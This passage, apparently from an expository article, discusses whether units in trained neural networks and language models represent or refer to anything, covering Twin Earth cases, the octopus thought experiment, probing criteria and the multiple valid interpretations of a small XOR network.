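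The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a middle position, which Landau and Keren recommend for AI. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as he learned from feedback and his successful behaviour became stable. By this standard, a chance network might acquire content if further training or selection by its users kept it working. Landau and Keren think this flexibility matters for language models, which did not evolve biologically.

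In a more practical case, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. Suppose the teacher mislabels 5% of the test pictures and the student copies it perfectly. The student scores 100% when judged by agreement with the teacher, but 95% when judged by what the pictures show. Whether it misrepresents the other 5% depends on whether its purpose was to copy the teacher or to recognise things, and even a fully known training history supports both descriptions.

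### Whether units trained on text refer to anything

A student network may never receive a photograph of water that a person labelled, and a text-only language model receives no photographs at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals usually follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the people on the islands itself. Its messages containing the word "coconut" may look sensible, but they don't seem to be about coconuts, because the octopus has only had contact with signals.

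Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by imagining an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings would have data about sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would learn only from records of people's contact with the world. They conclude that text carries less information about the world than such recordings, but that this is a difference of degree.

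They also compare training on text to learning from testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because their words connect, through other speakers, to people who have. A language model adds a link to this chain, and by the same reasoning, a student model that learns from its output adds another.

Testimony provides the causal connection, but Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a suitable purpose. Predicting the next word concerns only text, but they argue that training on human feedback can add a purpose that concerns the world. People rank a model's answers partly by how truthful they are, and the model learns to produce answers that would rank highly. A false answer then fails by a standard that depends on the facts. They suggest, less confidently, that a prompt containing worked examples can set such a standard temporarily, and that training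 on records of a board game may set one for the game.

They see no obvious way for training on matching images with captions to give CLIP, the network with the Spider-Man unit, a purpose that concerns the world. Surprisingly, on their view, a chat model that has never received an image may therefore refer to dogs, while CLIP does not. One could object that CLIP's training penalises it for matching a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat, and this standard seems to depend on what is in the photograph.

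It is also unclear how feedback on whole answers would make a single unit refer to something. A unit for water could form while the model learns to predict text, then keep the same incoming and outgoing weights during later training on feedback. If the feedback training makes the unit refer to water, it does so in the finished model but not in a version saved before that training. Comparing the unit's own weights in the two versions would not reveal this difference.

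### Criteria that researchers can test

Harding tries to avoid these disputes. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, and describes how to test them:

1. Information: train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the property from the activations, and check that it works on new inputs.
2. Use: change the activations so that suitable probes can read less about the property, while leaving everything else as unchanged as possible. If the network does worse at its task, it was using the information.
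3. Misrepresentation: change what the activations indicate about the property and check whether the later layers respond accordingly.

In one of her hypothetical examples, BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it took "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the activations so that they represent "waltzes" as a noun should correct the answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews experiments of this kind and concludes that they give preliminary support to the claim that language models represent features of grammar.

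The criteria depend on the choice of inputs as much as earlier tests do. If every red background in the inputs comes with a 0, a unit that responds only to red can pass all three tests for the digit. Adding a 7 on a red background would make the unit fail.

Harding also takes the task as given, deliberately leaving open what connects a network to the world. Training history makes no difference to what the two W units misrepresent. Both misrepresent pictures of XYZ if a researcher defines the task as recognising H₂O, and both misrepresent pictures of H₂O if the task is to recognise XYZ.

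In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. The robustness requirement excludes some accidental correlations. For example, a unit for red does not meet the conditions for representing 0, because the network stops naming digits correctly once the backgrounds vary.

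The robustness condition also supports giving both units the same content. If someone replaced the water in front of the camera with XYZ, the network would still output "water", so its behaviour tracks the liquid's appearance much more closely than it tracks H₂O. However, Yetman does not claim that the conditions are necessary, so W could fail them and still represent H₂O.

Chalmers suggests several ways for interpretability researchers to deal with Twin Earth. They can include facts about the surroundings when they interpret a system, though it may be hard to know which facts are relevant. They can limit themselves to "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. Or they can use the surroundings where they know them and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which refers to a different liquid on each planet. Chalmers thinks that mental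 states have both narrow content and "wide" content, which depends on the environment. If the networks are similar, the two W units can differ in wide content but share narrow content.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even the narrow content of a unit may not have a single correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two algorithms that the network might be using. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether they are not both on, and gives 1 if both checks succeed. The other looks for "only A" and "only B", and gives 1 if it finds either:

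| A, B | At least one on | Not both on | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly. The researchers found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to groups of units so that changing the units always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They also found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. These parts had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, an average of about 536 each.

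One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit adds its inputs, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows of the table. The unit computes "at least one" if activations of 1 or more count as "on", and "both" if only 2 counts as "on".

The number of explanations grew quickly with the width of the layers and fell when the network had to learn several operations at once. No network in the experiments had exactly one interpretation of this kind. The 85 parts are a little less troubling than they sound, because the researchers tested each with the rest of the network removed. The tests show that each part could do the job, but not that the intact network uses it. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they come from interventions on the intact network.

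Training history would not obviously help to choose between these explanations. Training rewarded the network only for the right output, and both algorithms produce it. A functional-role theory has the same problem if several descriptions of the role are equally good. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control a network. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and recommend judging decompositions by how well they serve a particular purpose.

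### When the history matters

Some questions about a unit's meaning can't be answered without the training history. Under most of the theories above, a language model's unit for uranium refers to uranium only if there is some causal path from uranium to the unit. The weights and activations don't show whether that path exists, so someone would have to find out where the training text came from.

A network's training history can also help decide what counts as an error, but so can the use it is put to. If the Earth network labels XYZ as water, it has arguably failed at what its training selected it for. But a customer on Twin Earth who bought it to find the local liquid would say it works perfectly. The customer's standard usually matters more for repairing or evaluating a network.

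A network's training history is useful evidence for predicting its behaviour on new inputs, because researchers can never test them all. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, all the stars in the training pictures were at the top right or bottom left. That is a good reason to test the network on stars in other positions, which a researcher who ignored the training pictures might not think to do.

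Once two networks are known to have identical weights, knowing their training histories does not improve such predictions. If one of the water networks misclassifies glass as water, the other will too, so test results for the Earth network also apply to its twin.
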